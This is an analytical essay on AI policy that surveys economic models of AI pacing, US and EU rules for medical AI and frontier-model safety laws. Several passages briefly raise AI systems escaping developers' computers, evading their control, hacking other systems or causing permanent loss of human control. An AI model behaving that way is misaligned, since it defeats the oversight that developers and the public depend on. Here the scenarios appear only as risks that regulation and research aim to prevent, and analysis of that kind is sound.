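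They also consider a cruder rule, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors below a chosen level of potential damage may adopt AI freely, and the rest must wait until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation if companies ignore part of the damage. The regulator still has to know roughly which sectors are dangerous.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that evidence of danger arrives at the same rate however many sectors adopt AI, though they acknowledge that early adoption might teach people more. Where people learn mostly from use, there is less reason to wait and more reason to run small trials.

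The bigger limitation for the two-part position is that the model assumes AI improves at a fixed rate, regardless of how widely it is adopted. The model supports treating a clinic differently from a power grid, but it can't show whether developers should slow down. Limits by sector also don't protect against an AI system that escapes from its developer's own computers.

### Growth against extinction risk

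Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should run a technology that makes them richer but could kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a risk of extinction *h*. As people get richer, each year of life becomes more valuable to them, so they have more to lose. They should stop when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*h*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption *c*. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates, and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so *v* is about 6.

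Suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People should then run it until *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- **Logarithmic utility.** Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. For *v* to rise from 6 to 10, the natural logarithm of consumption has to rise by 4, which means a 55-fold increase in consumption. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.
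- **More curved utility.** Economists describe the curvature with a number, *γ*, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If *γ* is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, then *v* = 7*c* − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of about 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*h* is 5, which is below 6, and people shouldn't run the technology at all under either assumption. One additional percentage point of yearly risk thus cuts the time from 40 years to none. Jones says that both risk figures are made up.

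In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk and lets AI lengthen lives. The table shows the highest acceptable chance of extinction. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
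| *γ* = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| *γ* = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2, well-being has a maximum, and the average American is already at six-sevenths of it, so even infinite wealth could make a year of life only a sixth better. Living longer has no such limit, because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first before discounting. People who are poor today are further from the maximum, so they would accept more risk for higher consumption.

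This result matters for the two-part position because the acceptable risk depends on whether narrow medical tools can halve the death rate, which nobody knows. If they did so first, without any risk of extinction, the highest acceptable risk for the more dangerous technology would be about 4.3% by Jones's formula (with *γ* at 2 and growth at 10%), since only the extra consumption would be left to gain. If only superhuman AI can lengthen lives that much, the limit is 29%.

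Giving more weight to the future makes the acceptable risk more extreme. With *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, less discounting lowers it from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the death rate halves. Jones's planner has to launch now or never. Bostrom's earlier argument that anyone who counts future generations should put safety far ahead of speed allowed people to launch later, so the two results don't directly conflict. Jones notes that safety research could make a delay worthwhile but leaves it out of the calculation.

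Jones's planner also can only use or reject a single technology that brings growth, cures and danger together. The model can show what a benefit is worth, but not whether people could have it without the danger.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

People can learn about a technology by using more of it or by waiting for its effects to appear. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model both kinds of learning together in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad for society, and it can't scale back down. The company may know more than a regulator, and it either gains more than society does from success or loses less from failure.

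Their solution is a cap that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Suppose a regulator relying on the public evidence would let an AI agent serve a million people this year and five million next year if nothing goes wrong. The regulator sets those numbers as caps and lets the company expand more slowly if it chooses.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than this cap. If the company knows nothing extra and goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the company has private evidence of danger, it may go more slowly to avoid its own losses, which also helps society. A tax could discourage the company from scaling up even when that would be good for everyone. They also prove that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the cap is the only one of the rules with this guarantee that a regulator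 would never have reason to replace later.

The proof covers many kinds of company and many ways of learning, so it doesn't depend on a particular estimate of risk. But it only shows what form a limit should take. To set the number, the regulator has to judge how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

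They also use one quantity for the scale of "deployment or development", so a cap on the number of clinics using an existing tool is the same in the model as a cap on the size of the next AI system. A regulator could apply the idea to each separately, but the proof doesn't show how a loose cap on one would affect a strict cap on the other.

### Promising both safety and a deadline

Supporters of pacing often want to limit danger without letting a rival catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can promise both. The answer depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

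Gan takes most of the model's inputs from the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for. At full speed in the model, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. The regulator can allow at most a year of delay, so the transition has to finish within 30 months.

If safety researchers learned nothing, the final model in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. To meet the ceiling, they would need to halve the danger almost six times, which would take about 17 of the 30 months even if a company used all its chips for safety research. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

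One workable plan is to do a year of safety research first and then follow the original development schedule. Because the company's computing power quadruples during that year, it can keep to the schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The company can keep both promises this way as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

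However, customers would get nothing from the company for 30 months, and over five years they would lose 13% of the value of its services. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another plan would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1%, but customers would still lose about half of the services in the first two years. Someone who wants both caution and fast adoption would find either plan hard to accept if clinics depended on the company's models.

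Gan also proves a result that doesn't depend on these inputs. If safety research achieves nothing and running a dangerous model carries a risk each month, steadily slower development raises the total risk, because each model stays in use for longer. A slowdown helps only if people learn enough during it.

### Why competitors may race anyway

A shared catastrophe might seem to give every company a reason to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't when the winner takes nearly everything. Two competitors are close to deploying artificial general intelligence worth *V*. It is safe with probability *π*. Otherwise, each competitor suffers a loss *D*, whoever deployed it. Deployment costs *I*. If the loser gets nothing, the expected payoffs are

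- for the one that deploys first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the other: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a competitor compares them. Going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

In an invented example with *V* = 100, *π* = 50%, *D* = 300 and *I* = 10, the first to deploy expects to lose 110 and the other expects to lose 150. Each would rather go first, although both would lose nothing if neither deployed. With the other values unchanged, competitors race once the prize, *V*, exceeds 20, but deployment benefits the two of them together only if the prize exceeds 620. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, they would still race once the prize exceeded 20, but it would have to exceed 6,020 for deployment to benefit them together. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which a competitor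 deploys despite expecting a loss.

A competitor that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry, because the catastrophe terms no longer cancel and a larger *D* makes going first more attractive.

Tan suggests two remedies. A company could put up money that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate, but no company could put up enough to match the losses from a global catastrophe. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize with the loser. In the example, the loser's share would have to be at least about 48% for competitors to wait until deployment was worthwhile for both.

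The cancellation depends on assuming that someone will deploy. Tan compares going first with going second and doesn't let both competitors keep waiting. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, do allow that, and they find that a greater danger can stop a race. In their model:

1. Two companies choose how fast to advance, and either can pause or resume at any time.
2. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, slower than the companies' top speed.
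3. When the leading company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits.
4. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is intermediate, they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because a company would do better to slow down even if the other kept racing.

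Suppose two equally advanced companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced and by 5% if both paced themselves to match safety research. If racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year, both would be better off pacing. Each might still be tempted to pull ahead, so pacing also depends on how quickly the other could respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, which supports giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models.

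The two models differ mainly in whether competition has a final, irreversible prize. Competition so far looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, because developers keep releasing new AI systems and rivals catch up within months. Recursive self-improvement could make competition more like Tan's model if the first company to achieve it gained a lead that nobody could close.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. With the AI Futures Project's inputs, three racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to serve the companies' joint interests would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. However, the 18 months are an input, because Gan sets the strength of competition to produce that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is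 below about 12%, no strength of competition in the model produces an 18-month finish.

A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partway. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their research immediately, because none could get ahead. This gives some support to Zuckerberg's preference for openness, but Gan notes that real companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish.

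### Which models can test the two-part position

To test the position, a model needs separate choices about using existing AI and developing stronger AI. Most of these models don't have them.

| Model | Are deployment and development separate choices? | What nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | No: only deployment is a choice | How large and reversible the damage would be in each sector |
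| Jones | No: one decision covers both | The risk of extinction and the value of extra consumption |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | No: one scale covers both | Where to set the cap |
| Gan, on risk ceilings | Yes, within one company | How productive safety research is |
| Tan | No: the only choice is when to deploy | Whether the winner would take everything |
| Fudenberg and Koh | No: companies earn money from whatever they have built | How quickly the risk grows as AI outpaces safety |
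| Gan, on racing | Partly: customers get computing power, but companies ignore this when choosing their speed | The risk at full speed and the strength of competition |

Two results hold under quite different assumptions. The first is that companies tend to move too fast when others bear part of the harm, whether from careless use in one industry or from a race to build superhuman AI. The second is that a delay is worth only as much as people learn or fix during it. The figures, such as 40 years of gradual adoption, a 33% risk of extinction or a 69-month slowdown, could all change greatly under different assumptions.

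*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to testing the combination of fast adoption and caution about superhuman systems. It models a company that divides its chips among serving customers, making its models more capable, and making them safer. The paper examines whether, if a regulator wants more safety research, the chips should come from serving customers or from capability research.

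Slowing capability research delays better models and the date when the company can turn its research chips over to customers. In Gan's main scenario, where customers can use all those chips immediately, they lose less when the company takes chips from them than when it takes chips from capability research. If customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. Cutting capability research as well would reduce the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

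The answer changes when research already uses a large share of the chips, because cutting it then causes less delay. In the model, taking chips from capability research does less harm than taking them from services once research's share exceeds 64%. One leading developer's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the company should slow capability research before it cuts services, as supporters of the two-part position would want.

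This support is limited because Gan assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses top human experts. In the model, reaching that point early therefore brings customers large benefits and no further risk. People who want to prohibit superintelligence expect the greatest danger to begin at about that point. If they are right, the model overstates the benefit of getting there and makes slower research look worse than it is.

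Gan also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the company does, so serving more customers doesn't help pay for the next model. In reality it does, as Anthropic's revenue shows. A better test would include that link and let a regulator set separate limits for clinics, agents at work and frontier research. It could then show how much extra development each kind of adoption pays for, and whether a limit on research would offset it.

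## Rules that speed or slow medical AI

Regulators already treat medical AI separately from frontier research, under medical device law. How soon a clinic gets a new tool depends partly on whether that law covers the software and, if so, how much evidence the regulator requires.

### When software is a medical device in the United States

In US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A general-purpose chatbot can therefore become a device if its maker sells it for diagnosis, but not just because people ask it about their symptoms. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk), and usually asks for more evidence for higher classes.

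The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some software out of the definition, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. One exemption covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps a health professional decide what to do. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes law firms' articles, the software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from a device that records signals.
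2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Mammography software fails the first criterion because it analyzes images, and a symptom checker for patients fails the third because its user isn't a health professional. AI Consult, the tool from the Kenyan trials, would come closer to an exemption if a company sold it in the United States, since it works from the written record and advises a clinician. The fourth criterion would be the hardest for it to meet, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, though a clinician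 could still check the advice against a guideline.

The maker of exempt software needs no FDA review before selling it, so hospitals have to find out for themselves whether it works.

### What the FDA relaxed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its interpretation of the four criteria, which Congress had not changed. Critics of the 2022 interpretation, including former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb, feared that developers would deliberately limit what their products could do to avoid regulation. Martin Makary, the commissioner at the time of the revision, said it would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They find it unusual that the FDA made such large changes without asking for public comment.

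The biggest change concerns software that recommends a single option. Under the 2022 guidance, such software was a device, which gave developers a reason to list several treatments even when only one made sense. The FDA still considers it a device but won't enforce device requirements if the option is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets the other criteria. Mondaq gives the FDA's example of software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA doesn't explain in the guidance how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one, and makers have an interest in concluding that it is.

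The FDA also removed most of the text that automatically classified software for urgent decisions as a device. It will now consider urgency and the degree of automation when deciding whether a professional can really review the advice. This is a reasonable test, because a doctor with two minutes to act can't check much. But it leaves makers of software such as sepsis warnings unsure whether their products need approval. The Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of cases, which is a good reason to keep such products under review.

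Three smaller changes also favour developers:

- Routine measurements taken at separate visits, such as blood pressure, generally no longer count as a "pattern" under the first criterion.
- A developer may describe the software's general approach where the FDA previously recommended explaining its logic or methods.
- The FDA won't focus on wearable products that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen levels, if they are solely for wellness and meet certain conditions.

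A day later, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled devices, according to ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical equipment. But MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The closest publicly announced candidates include Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. Both received Breakthrough designation in 2026. This designation helps a company through development and review but isn't an approval, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out.

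On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Older medical software takes a limited range of inputs and returns a fixed kind of output, so a developer can test it fairly thoroughly. A generative tool is harder to test because it accepts almost any question and can answer similar questions differently. It may also change when the supplier of its underlying model releases an update.

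**Risk.** The paper places each function of a device on two axes, as a second legal analysis on Mondaq (2026) describes. The first axis is how far the function acts on its own, with four positions:

1. It gives information without directing anyone to act, for example a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It directs someone to act, for example by strongly urging a patient to seek emergency care.
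3. It acts under a health professional's supervision.
4. It acts fully autonomously.

The second axis is how much harm a wrong output would cause if someone relied on it. Prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if the software is equally independent in both cases. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm in an existing international standard for device safety. More autonomy makes an error more likely to reach the patient because fewer people can stop it.

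The FDA is considering an approach to testing medical AI modelled on how physicians qualify. New doctors take exams and then practise under supervision, without being tested on every possible patient. A device would first go through benchmarking, which would test its clinical knowledge, reasoning, communication and safety. The second stage, clinical confirmation, would examine how it performs in realistic conditions. This could mean running it on past patients' data, letting it work in a clinic without anyone acting on its output (shadow deployment), using actors as patients, asking clinicians to judge real cases, or running a randomised trial. The maker would have to test the finished product, not just the model inside it.

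Lenz finds these methods reasonable but notes that they are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation. She also thinks the paper skips the earlier step of explaining how a maker should specify what a product with variable outputs is supposed to do. Without that specification, it is hard to say what counts as passing a test.

**Uncertainty before approval.** In the boldest proposal, the FDA could accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before approval if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review samples of real cases, and watch for declining performance. The FDA has suggested similar trade-offs for other devices, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to make them.

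The lawyers disagree about how much of this the FDA could do under current law. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before approval fit existing procedures, but some of the monitoring ideas may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) concludes that the whole approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law. Senator Bill Cassidy has circulated a draft bill that would create a way to pay for AI tools and let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026).

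Formal rules may take years, and individual approvals set policy in the meantime. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that.

### Three versions of one assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant for patients with high blood pressure. One version shows the clinician a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, the next recommends a drug, and the last sends the prescription to a pharmacy on its own. Covington notes that the discussion paper doesn't say how much evidence each position on the axes requires, so the last column of the table is inferred from the methods the paper lists.

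| Version | Autonomy | Consequence of an error | Evidence it might need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Informational, non-directive | Limited to moderate: treatment may start too late or unnecessarily, but there is usually time to correct it | None for the FDA if it meets the four criteria; otherwise, a comparison of its predictions with what happened to past patients |
| Recommends | Informational, action-directing | Moderate to severe: some blood pressure drugs can harm a fetus or damaged kidneys | Possibly none for the FDA if only one drug is appropriate; otherwise, benchmarks that include such patients, shadow deployment and clinicians' judgements of real cases |
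| Prescribes | Action-taking, fully autonomous | The same as for the version that recommends, but with nobody checking first | All of the above, then a prospective study of patients, preferably randomised, and regular review of samples after approval |

The last two versions can make the same mistakes but differ in how often those mistakes reach a patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant chooses a harmful drug in 1% of cases. If clinicians catch 80% of these errors, 0.2% of patients get a harmful drug, compared with 1% if the assistant prescribes alone. But if clinicians trust the assistant and catch only 20%, the figure is 0.8%, and their supervision adds little. The experiment in which wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists shows that clinicians can trust a system too much. A maker who relies on human supervision to justify weaker evidence should therefore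 have to measure how many errors the supervisors catch.

The first version may also turn into the second during a conversation. A clinician who sees a high risk score will naturally ask which drug to start. This is why the FDA is considering whether to assess conversational devices over realistic exchanges. The company would have to either stop its assistant from recommending drugs or test those recommendations as well.

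The evidence a medical AI needs could depend more on the disease it handles than on how autonomously it acts. An assistant that only recommends clot-dissolving drugs for strokes might need stronger evidence than one that renews a blood pressure prescription on its own, because clot-dissolving drugs can cause fatal bleeding.

### Disagreements in the public comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The disagreements mostly concern who is responsible, how to place products on the axes, and what to test.

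In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want manufacturers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because, the groups argue, manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate them. The same dispute came up after an earlier FDA request about monitoring AI devices in use. According to MedTech Dive, patients asked for stronger reporting and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, while device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

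The medical groups are right that a single doctor can't measure a product's error rate. A maker can't do it alone either, because hospitals hold the records that show what happened to patients. On December 3, 2026, ECRI announced an FDA contract to analyse 12 months of data on AI devices from hospitals across the country, test some devices itself and publish the results. Hospitals can join until March 2027, so useful results are unlikely before 2028.

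In its letter *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples, without which two companies could classify similar products differently. It also worries that sudden jumps in requirements would encourage makers to design products around a boundary instead of reducing risk. This concern is fair, and the January exemption for a single appropriate option creates such a boundary.

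The Chamber's other two objections are less convincing as general rules. It doesn't want the FDA to presume that tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals. Patients are usually worse than clinicians at spotting a wrong answer, and the discussion paper acknowledges that some will be harmed by relying on one. But a tool that, like a leaflet, gives patients information to discuss at their next appointment is safer than one that tells them to change a dose. A presumption that a maker can overturn with evidence would take account of both points.

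It also rejects "competency" as a standard and calls for tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The tests should count errors in both directions, since sending too many people to hospital also does harm. Task-specific results are easier to interpret, and good exam answers don't guarantee better care, as the Kenyan trial suggests. But clinicians will ask an open-ended assistant about tasks nobody listed in advance, so the FDA would probably need general tests for safe behaviour on unfamiliar questions as well as specific tests for the uses a maker advertises.

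### The European Union adds a second law

The EU exempts much less software. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in Class IIa or higher. The maker then needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. All three versions of the blood pressure assistant would probably need one, including the version that only shows a risk score.

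The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an outside assessment. The system's maker must then manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep logs, design the system so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate and secure. Hospitals also have duties, such as monitoring the system and assigning competent people to supervise it. The Act thus splits responsibility between makers and users, an arrangement that American medical groups want to avoid.

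Device law already requires risk management, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale. The AI Act partly repeats these requirements, though makers can combine the paperwork and have one notified body check compliance with both laws. The Act's main additions for medical AI are rules on training data, logs and human oversight. These could catch faults such as software that works badly for patients who were rare in its training data.

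The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards that makers need were late. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new date of August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, medical AI in Europe therefore has to comply with device law but not yet with the high-risk duties.

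In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where those duties don't apply directly. The EU could then add AI requirements through device law. This would spare makers from following two overlapping laws, but the protections would depend on how much of the AI Act the EU later copied into device law.

The postponement probably speeds up adoption less than it seems to, because makers must still comply with medical device law. Even with that law in place, many Swedish regions began adopting AI-supported mammography.

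### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions on its own for people with chronic conditions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company that accepts certain conditions, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. But a state can't waive federal device law, so the pilot doesn't settle what the FDA would require.

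The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, injections and drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Patients pay $4 per renewal. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and after that the AI can renew drugs in that class by itself.

Prescription renewals are a sensible place to begin. A clinician has already chosen the drug, and a patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking it. The main danger is that the AI will fail to detect a change since the first prescription, such as a pregnancy or a decline in kidney function.

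The review of 250 renewals is a fairly weak safeguard against rare errors. Even if physicians found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2% (1,200 mistakes in 100,000 renewals), by the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure. Physicians would need to review 3,000 renewals without finding a mistake to lower that limit to 0.1%.

Before the launch, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans matched physicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The four disagreements are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 0.2% to 2%. Urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and agreement between the AI and a physician doesn't prove that either was right. A useful evaluation of the pilot would compare patients who used the AI with similar patients who didn't, and count missed doses, harmful renewals and cases that the AI should have passed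 to a physician.

### When lighter rules help patients

Lighter rules help most when a product works, users can easily notice its errors, and a clinic can go back to the old method. AI-supported mammography in Sweden largely meets these conditions. Lighter rules do the most harm when a poor product looks useful and nobody counts its failures, as with the Epic Sepsis Model.

Regulators rarely know in advance whether a product will help or harm patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skipping a year-long review brings ten products to hospitals a year earlier. Six of them each prevent 100 serious complications in that year. The other four, which the review would have stopped, each cause 50 a year. Early approval therefore prevents 600 complications, but the harmful products cause 200 a year until hospitals stop using them. If monitoring leads hospitals to drop them after one year, the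 net benefit is 400 fewer complications. If that takes three years, the harm cancels the benefit, and if it takes longer, the lighter rule does net harm.

The FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before approval depends on how quickly monitoring finds bad products and whether anyone then withdraws them. Exempting a product from device law is riskier than approving it early on condition of monitoring, because an exemption removes the review without replacing it. The January changes created more exemptions months before the FDA commissioned ECRI's monitoring system, which will cover AI-enabled devices but not exempt software.

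Fewer rules also don't always speed up adoption. In a letter that predates the discussion paper, CTA, a technology industry group, complained that there was no standard way to prove the clinical validity of generative AI tools. It said this made the tools harder for health care providers to adopt and for insurers to cover. A clear test would cost makers money but could persuade hospitals to buy a product sooner.

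A regulator could also approve a product in stages, under the kind of rising cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. The blood pressure assistant might start by recommending drugs in 20 clinics, expand to 200 if reviewers found few harmful errors, and begin prescribing only after a trial.

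## Safety regulation for the most capable models and what each position asks of it

Medical device law can keep a blood pressure assistant out of clinics until its maker has enough evidence, but it has little power over the company that trained the underlying model. Frontier AI laws apply to that company. As of December 2026, such laws in the United States and the European Union mostly require the largest developers to assess severe risks, publish their plans and report serious incidents. None of them forbids superintelligence or limits how quickly a company may advance toward it.

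### The laws and whom they cover

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws with the same basic design. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same day as New York's, but its main duties begin a year later. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

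The state entries in the table draw on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which compares the three laws, and on summaries of SB 53 by ZwillGen, a law firm.

| Law | Models covered | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Yearly outside audit | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 15 days, or 24 hours in some cases | No | $1 million per violation |
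| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, from 2028 | Same as New York |
| EU, AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Without undue delay | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In these states, every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and what they will do about them.

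The three states define catastrophic risk almost identically, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or other serious crime that the model carries out unsupervised, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. Harm from a clinical assistant that gave 500 patients the wrong drug over a year would fall outside this definition, because it would come from many small mistakes rather than one incident.

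California's law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, according to the official digest on CalMatters. This is useful because a company may use a model to help build its successor without ever releasing it to customers. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which New York's does not.

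But each developer chooses the risk thresholds in its own framework. The state can punish a company for breaking its promises or misleading the public, but not for promising too little. The fines are also small. At Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, a $1 million fine equals about 11 minutes of sales. The EU's 3% fine would be about $1.4 billion on a year's revenue at that rate.

The compute threshold may be a bigger weakness than the fines, since most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below it. If Anthropic has trained one model above the threshold, it counts as a frontier developer, but it does not have to produce transparency reports for the smaller models. A rival that reached the same capabilities with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and never trained anything larger would have no duties under these laws.

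The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also bring a smaller model under the rules if it is as capable as those above the threshold. Developers have to test their models, which includes trying to make them misbehave. They also have to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. The EU's law is the only one in force that gives a regulator a general power to remove a frontier model for safety reasons. That power doesn't cover a model that a company trains and uses only in California.

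### Voluntary commitments

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
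2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

This structure is sensible, and its first two layers should catch failures like OpenAI's slowness to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own tests. But as Business Standard points out, the accord contains no penalties and names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its evaluator and decide what the evaluator examines. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

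An executive order from the same day directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. If Congress adopted that usage, a ban on superintelligence would appear to cover AI such as mammography software, so anyone drafting a ban would have to define the term by capability.

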